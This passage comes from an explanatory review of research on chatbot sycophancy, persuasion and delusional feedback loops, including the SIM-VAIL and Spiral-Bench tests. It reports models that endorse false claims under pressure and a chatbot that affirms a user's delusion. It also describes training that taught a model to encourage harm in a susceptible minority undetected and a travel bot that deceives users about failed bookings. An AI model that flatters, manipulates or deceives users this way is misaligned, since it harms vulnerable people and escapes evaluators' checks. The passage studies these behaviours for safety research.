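Trials of companion chatbots have found weaker effects than one might expect from the lawsuits. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, the app Chail used, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. But with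 about 90 people in each group, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.20 found in the study of personal dilemmas.

In a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people over four weeks. They assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were linked to greater dependence. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have been a result of dependence as well as a cause. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, though the direction of cause is again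 uncertain.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship and followed people through 20 daily sessions. The chatbot's effects depended on both that strength and the amount of exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues list the study among other trials lasting a few weeks that, like their own, found no difference in emotional wellbeing.

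### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

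The open conversation probably worked because it was about the policy throughout, whereas somebody using a chatbot for recipes and work emails may rarely mention economic policy. Its openness probably wasn't the reason, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot intends to persuade them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This would help explain why researchers measure persuasion in the laboratory but Tadepalli found no sign of it outside.

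The same reasoning is less reassuring about delusional spirals, because there the user seeks out the conversation. Brooks returned to the same subject for three weeks, which is closer to a series of dedicated conversations than to eight weeks of occasional remarks. His chatbot also argued for a belief he was already forming, while the covert chatbot argued against people's views.

### Why the results differ

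The effects of persuasion and agreement are hard to compare on one scale. A chatbot that argues against people's opinions gives them reasons they may not have considered, and if it succeeds, their opinions change. A chatbot that agrees with them may only make them more confident in what they already think, so a study that records opinions but not confidence could miss its effect.

The topic matters too. Most people have heard arguments about feminism or economic policy from many sources, and in the feminism study, the opinions of those who didn't talk with a chatbot hardly changed. Fewer people know about a private quarrel, and the chatbot may be the only one giving an opinion that day. People may also rely heavily on AI when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent that leaned towards one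 of two defensible methods, chosen by a coin flip. The analysts went along with the agent on 86% of decisions. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

An average can also hide a few people who respond much more strongly. Suppose 99 of 100 participants are like user A in the two-variable model and one is like user B. All of them start at zero and talk for eight turns with a chatbot held at *c* = 1. The A users reach 0.74 and B reaches 1.87, so the group's average is 0.75. From this average, a researcher would estimate the mirroring chatbot's loop gain at about 0.6 and call the chatbot safe, even though the gain for B is 1.8.

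Ibrahim and colleagues looked for more susceptible people but found no larger effects among those with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found effects across a wide range of people. These results count against the idea that only unusual people respond to flattery, but the traits studied are poor stand-ins for mania or a week without sleep. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% applied to the 3,160 people in the covert-argument trial, about two of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to learn much about the effect on such people.

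### Which part of the loop they measured

None of these experiments measures the whole feedback loop: how the chatbot changes the user, how this change alters the chatbot's next behaviour, and how that behaviour affects the same user.

| Study | Effect on the person | Effect of the person on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Measured | Measured, but in different people |
| Cheng and colleagues | Measured | Possible during the chat, but not measured |
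| Frantzi and colleagues | Measured | Observed in the chatbot's wording and arguments |
| Naveed and Fain | Measured | Measured separately, with scripted users |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Measured | Possible during a session, then erased |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Measured | The covert chatbot opposed the person's original view |

Frantzi and colleagues come closest to observing influence in both directions within one conversation. When the chatbot held that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by 92% of the users who agreed with it, but only 24% of those who disagreed. Late in these conversations, its wording also began to move towards the user's. So the user's opinion affected what the chatbot said, but the researchers did not test whether the chatbot responded to changes in that opinion during the conversation.

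Naveed and Fain tested how well the chatbot kept to correct answers by having scripted users repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version still had 82% of its answers right at the end, compared with 60% for the uninstructed version and 9% for the more sycophantic one. Yet these versions changed people's opinions at similar rates. Three or four exchanges may be too few for such differences to build up, since even user B's belief takes five turns to pass its starting point.

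Users can also change the chatbot behaviour they encounter without altering the context or retraining the model, by choosing a different chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. People were also more willing to return to a chatbot after being told they were right. Together, these findings suggest a slow loop in which flattery makes people more likely to seek out flattery. To test for it, researchers would have to let people choose again after weeks of use and see whether those who had been flattered chose differently.

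## How the chatbot changes during use and retraining

Developers test the version of a chatbot that they are about to release. If its behaviour then shifts with its user, the test covers only its initial behaviour.

Even a chatbot with fixed habits is likely to shift somewhat. In the two-variable model, the mirroring chatbot's endorsement rises from 0.4 towards 0.8 with a steady user, although *d* and *e* never change. Memory and retraining can also change *d* and *e* themselves.

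### Disputing a correct answer

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open-weight models respond to a user's false claim, using 500 medical questions and 1.2 million trials. In the single-turn trials, the user's first message contained both the question and the claim. In the multi-turn trials, the model answered the question first and the user then disputed the answer. When the user offered no evidence, the models endorsed the claim in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. The multi-turn figure includes only trials in which the model's first answer was correct, so ignorance can't explain the higher rate.

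"Multi-turn" here means one follow-up message, so the study provides little evidence about long conversations. GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both kinds of trial. In 2025, Fanous and colleagues ran tests with questions from the same collection and found the opposite pattern, with more sycophancy when the claim came first.

Fake evidence also had opposite effects. When the user cited several invented sources, the rate rose to 3.08% in single-turn trials but fell to 5.67% in multi-turn trials. Two of the models write out readable reasoning before they reply, and they devoted more of it to checking the user's evidence when they had already given an answer. In the rare multi-turn cases where over 40% of the reasoning re-examined their own answer, they endorsed the false claim about 77% of the time. Ping and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its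 reply.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the form of the challenge matters. A user's stated opinion enters the model's processing early and biases the answer the model retrieves. A bare "Are you sure?" works through different components, which suppress the original correct answer. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss one route to sycophancy.

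*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) is the best of these studies on sustained pressure. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. The odds that the defender had switched sides rose by about 65% each round. On a topic where the chance of a switch was 1% in the first round, it would be about 48% by the tenth.

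Giving the defender a profile of its opponent, with details such as age, education and personality, made no significant difference. But when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, the odds of a switch more than doubled. In a similar test, the opponent had a long-term goal but kept pressing for something that would undermine that goal. Personal arguments multiplied the odds of the defender siding with the immediate wish by 4.6. What users say about themselves in an argument may matter more than a profile given to the chatbot. But some of these switches could be reasonable, since the researchers had told the defender that it could reconsider.

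A profile had mixed effects on single replies. Across nine models, it made answers to requests for personal advice more emotionally validating, but also more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, it made most of the models more open to the user's view.

### When the assistant's character drifts

Post-training teaches a model to play a particular character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies how firmly models stay in this character. The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 other characters, from reviewers to ghosts, and recorded the numbers the models computed internally as they wrote. They found the direction in these numbers that best separates the default assistant from the other characters. A reply's position along this direction measures how assistant-like the model was when writing it.

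The researchers next had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistant stayed in character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one staged conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was developing a new kind of awareness, and said family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

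The drift depended mostly on the content of the user's latest message, which explained 53–77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Practical questions tended to bring a drifted model back. In real chat logs, by contrast, the chatbot's own delusional replies had a lasting influence on later ones. The two findings may still be compatible, because the user's latest message is itself a product of the conversation so far, and because a chatbot can endorse a delusion while sounding like an ordinary assistant. For example, ChatGPT wrote computer code and letters to officials for Brooks, which might have looked normal on this measure.

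Lu and colleagues also limited how far the internal numbers could move from the assistant's usual range. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. In the conversation about awareness, the restricted model no longer encouraged the delusion. However, the researchers replayed the user's original messages word for word, and a real user might have calmed down, argued or gone to another chatbot. The replay therefore shows only how the chatbot's side of the loop changes.

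Other work suggests that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave models formatting rules and then increasingly conflicting instructions, or had them play customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn they measured the gap, *D*, between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. They estimated where the gap would settle by fitting the line

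change in *D* = *k* − *m*·*D*,

which gives no further change on average when *D* = *k*/*m*. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal twice along the way.

These runs lasted about ten turns and used unemotional tasks. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation as the model under test, so if both had drifted in the same direction, the gap would not have shown it. More importantly, a conversation can level off at a harmful point, just as the mirroring chatbot's endorsement levels off too high for user B.

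Where a conversation settles may also depend on both parties. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model ended up with a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. GPT-4.1 nano's behavior with Claude was therefore only partly predictable from its conversations with itself.

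### The rule for updating the context

Whether a disturbance lasts also depends on how much of the conversation the software keeps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and disturbed the loop by inserting text along the way. Some loops added each output to a growing transcript ("append"), some replaced all earlier text with the latest output ("replace"), and others took the form of a dialogue. Kaplanski grouped the texts by similarity and counted a disturbance as lasting if the loop left its original group after the insertion and was still outside it at the end.

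In append loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters (roughly 2,000 words), a 400-token insertion had a lasting effect in about 36% of runs. When the loop kept its full history, this rose to about 50%, and to 75–80% for a 1,500-token insertion. The model was the same throughout. The effect lasted less often with the shorter transcript because the inserted text had usually dropped out of it before the run ended.

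Replace loops at first appeared much easier to disturb because the inserted text became the entire next context. When the model saw the text once without it replacing the context, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different group from an undisturbed run. In the append loops, two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so a researcher who compared one disturbed conversation with one undisturbed one could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the disturbance.

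A limited transcript would help a chatbot lose track of a delusional idea, but the chatbot would lose a correction just as easily. These loops also contained no people, who can bring back a lost idea by typing it in again. Kaplanski's groups are based only on how similar texts are, not on whether they are true or harmful.

### What memory carries over

A chatbot's memory is also a rule for updating the context, since it selects what carries over to later chats. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be neutral and factual. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for a similar failure, where a belief from an earlier session affects a new task that calls for evidence or newer information.

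*Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that memory makes a difference. The study generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and later tested the model on the same subject. Some models used one of three memory systems, while others read the earlier conversation. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic, and the step that selects what to store substantially increased the sycophancy. One plausible reason is that a stored note may record the user's belief but omit the chatbot's objection.

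The conversations were artificial and based on factual questions, so we can't tell how large the effect is for someone in distress. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general increase.

In the two-variable model, notes that only restore the level of endorsement from last week's chat make the belief start higher, but it grows or fades at the same rate as before. Notes that make the chatbot agree more readily raise *e*. For user B, an increase from 0.2 to 0.25 would be enough to make a fading belief grow. A developer who tested the chatbot with an empty memory would measure only the lower value.

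### How approval becomes a training signal

Retraining changes the model itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a small bias in people's ratings can become a large one in the model. In the paper's idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by exp(β·*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reply's reward is *r*, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

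Suppose a model endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and replies endorsing it earn 0.5 more reward than replies correcting it. With β = 1, training raises the rate to 29%. With β = 4, it rises to 65%. But if the model had initially endorsed the claim only 0.1% of the time, the rate would still be below 1% at β = 4. Training on biased ratings therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

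The bias comes from the people who compare replies, and the preference model learns it from their choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five such models on questions where they otherwise favoured the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong one, they switched to it in 12–87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic.

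OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how such a bias can reach the public. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it four days later. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

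OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had probably added to the sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

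Users also influence later models through what they write, since companies train on text from the internet. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a decline in which people rely on AI, produce poorer text and so worsen the next model. The simulation uses no real data. Its equations also treat people's reliance on AI as a fixed number, so changes in the model's quality never affect how well people think, and the feedback loop is not quite complete.

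### Treating susceptible users differently

The ability to tell users apart can make a chatbot more dangerous, even though it might also make the chatbot safe for both user C and user D, as suggested earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement.

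Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without such an obvious cue.

A model that harmed every user in this 2% and nobody else would score 98% on a test with a representative sample of users. A sample of 100 people would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the harmful behavior, since the trained model scored no differently from the original.

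Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot booked travel, however, filtering only changed how the chatbot learned to deceive users, from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking them out of booking.

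The study shows that training on approval can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Its ratings came from language models playing users in conversations of only one or two turns, so it can't show that any company's product does this. In the two-variable model, training on approval would give the chatbot a separate *e* for each kind of user, highest for those who reward agreement most.

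### Preferences that the system can change

OpenAI's promise to focus on long-term satisfaction assumes that people's later judgements are a better guide than their immediate reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) explains why this may not be enough. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that what people want stays the same, but the paper models a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as changing over time, partly because of what the system does.

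In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing earns zero, then showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps earns

−100 + 100·(*H* − 1) = 100·(*H* − 2).

From three steps onwards, the system does best by converting Bob. The original Bob would want it never to do this, and the converted Bob would want it to continue, so no policy is best by the standards of both.

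Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that one could give such a system and find problems with all of them. Five are listed here.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's satisfaction at each moment | It converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's satisfaction, judged at the end | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| What Bob wanted at the start | It can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
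| Bob's satisfaction with the next step only | It can still win quick approval at a later cost, as clickbait does |
| Outcomes that both versions of Bob prefer to inaction | In this example, it can only do nothing |

A system that plans further ahead can account for delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait, but it can also use forms of influence that take longer to work. A chatbot trained for long-term satisfaction might therefore avoid flattery that users later regret, but provide more of the flattery they come to depend on.

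The problem is less serious for factual beliefs, because a developer can reward accuracy whatever the user prefers. Whether Brooks had broken standard encryption, for example, did not depend on how he felt about it. It is harder to say how much companionship someone should want from a chatbot. If they come to prefer the chatbot to their friends, their satisfaction may be genuine, and there may be no neutral standard for judging the change.

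Later work has mostly developed this argument without resolving it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success at satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that an assistant fitted closely to someone's past preferences will suit them less and less as they and their society change.

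*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours training on each person's own preferences, but also warns of "preference laundering", in which users gradually adopt a system's aims as their own. Training on individual preferences would give a chatbot detailed knowledge of what each user rewards. The models that Williams and colleagues trained still learned which users to encourage with far less information.

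## Testing chatbots with simulated users

It would be unethical to assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that might make them worse, so researchers can instead have a language model play the patient and repeat the conversation with any number of chatbots. Developers' system cards describe running such tests before a release. A simulated user reacts to the chatbot, so these tests can include the feedback between them, which many other tests of long conversations omit.

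### Scripts and simulated users

The simplest safety test is to send a chatbot one prompt and grade the reply. In the two-variable model, this reveals only *e*, the chatbot's response to the user. A fixed script has several turns, so the result also depends on *d*, the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. But the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot writes, as if *b* were zero.

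*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts of this kind for 195 everyday tasks, each with three or four user messages and often with photographs. In one task, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later suggests using the same board to prepare tomatoes for a cold dish. A model passes if it deals with the danger once there is enough evidence for it and never gives unsafe advice. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each passed just over 92% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 55%.

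Every model gets the same messages, which makes the comparison fair. But if a model's first reply included a warning about the board, the next message would still be the question about the tomatoes, as though the user hadn't read the warning. When Deng and colleagues put all the messages of a task into a single request, the pass rates of the two best models changed by less than three percentage points. So for these two models, the scripted conversation seems to measure much the same thing as one long prompt.

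According to *TurnFlow* (2026), most earlier tests of conversations used fixed prompts, existing transcripts or user messages planned in advance. Simulated users are now more common. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built a simulated user for ImpactBench that plans each message based on the chatbot's last reply and the next point the researchers want the simulated user to raise.

A simulated user that reacts to the chatbot can expose failures that a script would miss. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots on WhatsApp. In one conversation, a chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, but withdrew its warning after the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. Someone writing a script would have had to guess that the user should object at that moment.

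A test with a simulated user involves all four numbers in the two-variable model, but *a* and *b* come from the language model playing the user and may be quite different from a person's.

### Thirty patients and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, one of the most thorough tests of this kind. SIM-VAIL tests whether chatbots enter "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that each seem supportive gradually reinforce the thinking behind a user's illness. Matthew Nour worked on both this paper and *Technological folie à deux*.

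Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six intentions. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, become a close companion, agree that symptoms are trivial, or treat suffering as admirable. Combining every vulnerability with every intention produced 30 users. One had paranoid psychosis, trusted almost nobody except the chatbot and tried to form a secret alliance with it.

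Each user talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots were two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. It was told to stay in character and write messages likely to make the chatbot fail, but never to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns.

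Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of which concern mental health. The main scale, "concerning behavior", runs from none to clearly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange without seeing the rest of the conversation.

Scores were highest with users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst score. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except xAI's.

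Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received. They conclude that this rules out favouritism. But they did not retest the other chatbots this way, so the two scores come from different users and judges.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

To check the automatic scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at *r* = 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The doctors agreed less with each other, with a correlation of *r* = 0.41 between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange.

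Disagreement among the doctors limits how well any judge's scores can correlate with a single doctor's. If the doctors' errors are independent, a judge whose scores matched their shared opinion exactly would correlate with one doctor at √0.41, or about 0.64. The model's correlation was roughly three quarters of that. Scores from two different judge models also correlated closely (*r* = 0.91) on whole conversations.

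The doctors saw one exchange at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the model can recognise a conversation that is slowly getting worse. Few of them may have been mental health specialists. Of the ten who named a specialty in the main account of the study, six were family doctors and none was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist scored a third of the full conversations and agreed well with the model, but this was not an independent check because the psychiatrist had helped design the study.

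In a separate comparison, four models scored their own replies 0.9 points lower, on average, than the other judges did. Weilnhammer and colleagues say this doesn't affect their results because no main judge was also a chatbot in the test. That is true of the scores for whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the separate exchanges, including its own, so its turn-by-turn results may look too good.

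### Escalation and the healthy control

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and did so fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four patterns. Some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and some worsened and then recovered.

Ending a conversation when the chatbot fails could make concerning behaviour appear to rise, because the last reply would often be the worst. To test this, the researchers extended the conversations that had stopped early to ten turns. The average score for concerning behaviour increased by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations kept their original pattern, so the stopping rule is probably not the main explanation for the rise.

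The simulated user's instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Because the user was trying to make the chatbot fail, it may have pressed harder each turn regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Concerning behaviour would then rise even if the chatbot had no influence on the user.

As a control, the researchers ran the six intentions with a psychologically healthy user, and the scores were significantly lower. They concluded that this confirmed the risk was specific to vulnerable users. But the healthy user also asked about milder things, such as putting off a difficult email or spending too much money. A chatbot that agreed just as readily with everyone would still get lower scores with this user, because agreeing to postpone an email does less harm than agreeing that somebody is being watched. The control shows that agreement is more dangerous for some people, but not whether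 chatbots agree more with those people.

### Changing one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran two experiments that gave more direct evidence of cause and effect. They went back to the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. About 500 conversations had a suitable reply. Almost none came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the researchers left that model out.

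In one experiment, a model rewrote the user message that came just before the bad reply, keeping the same person and tone but putting less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then generated a new reply to each version of the message. Including the original message was a sensible precaution, because a reply chosen for being unusually bad will often be better on a second attempt, even if the message hasn't changed.

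The calmer message made the reply much safer, with an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations of the differences between paired replies. This effect size is the magnitude of the published *t* statistic (−38.29) divided by the square root of the number of conversations. The result is strong evidence that what a user writes affects what the chatbot writes next.

In the other experiment, they replaced the bad reply itself with a safer one and let both parties continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer than in the unchanged conversation, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Over the next five replies, the average difference was 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. The difference seemed to shrink by 0.03 points a turn, but that could be chance.

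So one better reply had a small benefit that lasted at least five turns. The replaced replies had all scored 7 or more, so the rewriting had probably improved them by several points, but most of that improvement was gone by the next reply. This fits the finding of *The Assistant Axis* that a model's behaviour depends mostly on the user's latest message. It fits less well with Mehta and colleagues' finding, from real chat logs, that a chatbot's own replies have a long-lasting influence.

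The safer reply could have helped in two ways. It stayed in the context, where it could influence the chatbot directly, and it could also have calmed the simulated user, whose next message would then have put less pressure on the chatbot. Only the second effect passes through the feedback loop. With the values for user B and the mirroring chatbot, the direct effect would carry 0.5 of a change over to the next reply (*d*), and the effect through the user would carry over 0.18 (*b*·*e*). The experiment measured only the combined effect. The researchers could have separated the two by adding a third version of each conversation that kept the user's original next message.

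The benefit might be larger with real people. A simulated user instructed to make the chatbot fail may return to its plan after a calm reply, whereas a frightened person might take the chatbot's advice.

### How much of the variation belongs to whom

The SIM-VAIL scores differ between chatbots, between users and between particular pairings of the two. The published statistics make it possible to compare these differences, though Weilnhammer and colleagues did not do so.

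They report an *F* statistic for each factor, which is the variation due to that factor, per degree of freedom, divided by the variation among repeated runs of the same pairing. Degrees of freedom count the independent comparisons, so nine chatbots have eight. Multiplying *F* by the factor's degrees of freedom gives the total variation due to that factor, in the same units for every factor. These totals can be added because every pairing had the same number of conversations.

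Even a factor with no real effect would have an *F* of about 1, because of chance. Subtracting the degrees of freedom from each total removes the amount expected from chance. This matters most for the last row of the table, which has 160 degrees of freedom.

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | *F* | Total | Total minus chance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 8 | 102.40 | 819 | 811 | 42% |
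| Vulnerability | 4 | 105.72 | 423 | 419 | 21% |
| Intention | 5 | 26.68 | 133 | 128 | 7% |
| Vulnerability with intention | 20 | 17.42 | 348 | 328 | 17% |
| Vulnerability with chatbot | 32 | 4.65 | 149 | 117 | 6% |
| Intention with chatbot | 40 | 2.31 | 92 | 52 | 3% |
| All three together | 160 | 1.60 | 256 | 96 | 5% |

The chatbot accounts for 42% of the systematic variation. The user's vulnerability and intention, including their combination, account for 45%. The remaining 14% depends on which user met which chatbot (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Without the correction for chance, the 14% share would be 22%, or 12% if the last row were also left out.

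The scores measure only what the chatbot wrote, so they don't establish that the pair matters less than either party, even though the figures seem to suggest it. The 45% shows that chatbots behaved differently with different users, which means they were responding to the user. It can't show that the harm starts with the user, because nobody measured harm to a user.

The joint share doesn't measure feedback either. It would be high if one chatbot handled mania badly and another handled depression badly, even in single-turn conversations. A chatbot that drew every user into a spiral would instead add to the chatbot's 42%, even though feedback produced the spirals.

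The split also depends on which chatbots and users were tested. Diet explains little of the variation in people's height in a country where everyone eats well, and more where some people go hungry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, so its score can hardly have varied among the 30 users. In a test of nine chatbots like it, almost all of the systematic variation would disappear. Adding healthy users to the 30 would probably have increased the user's share.

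This near-perfect score may be more informative than the percentages. It supports the view that safety is a property of the model, since one model behaved well with every vulnerability and intention in the test. But the score was higher when GPT-5 was the user and judge, which is a reason for caution, and 30 simulated patients are a much narrower population than a billion users.

### The same model on different days

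SIM-VAIL used the model versions that companies sell to developers, which lack the instructions, filters and memory of a consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

The tests with simulated users build on *Spiral-Bench*, an existing test by Sam Paech. In its 30 conversations, a language model called Kimi K2 plays a highly suggestible person in search of answers. A judge model checks the tested chatbot's replies for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, and risky behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder reported that in the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

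Kirgis and colleagues used 14 of the 30 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. They tried each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded each reply.

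With GPT-4o, the developer version showed almost twice as much risky behaviour as the website, and the website suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the website was slightly worse. Testing through developer access can therefore make a product look more dangerous or safer than it is. This is consistent with Transluce's finding that consumer apps are not generally safer.

On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much risky behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so increasingly and peaked near the end. This difference matters because help is presumably more useful when the user's delusion has grown, but an average over the conversation would hide it.

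The researchers also compared their October 2025 developer-access results with Paech's August results for the same 14 openings. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but in October the protective behaviour was far more common. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, so a change in the testing method is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the GPT-5 name.

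August's poor result is also hard to reconcile with the score above 86 that The Decoder reported for GPT-5. The most likely explanation is that the name covered more than one model, since Kirgis and colleagues tested the version meant to match ChatGPT's. To interpret a report that "GPT-5" passed a safety test, readers need to know which version was tested, when, and how the testers accessed it.

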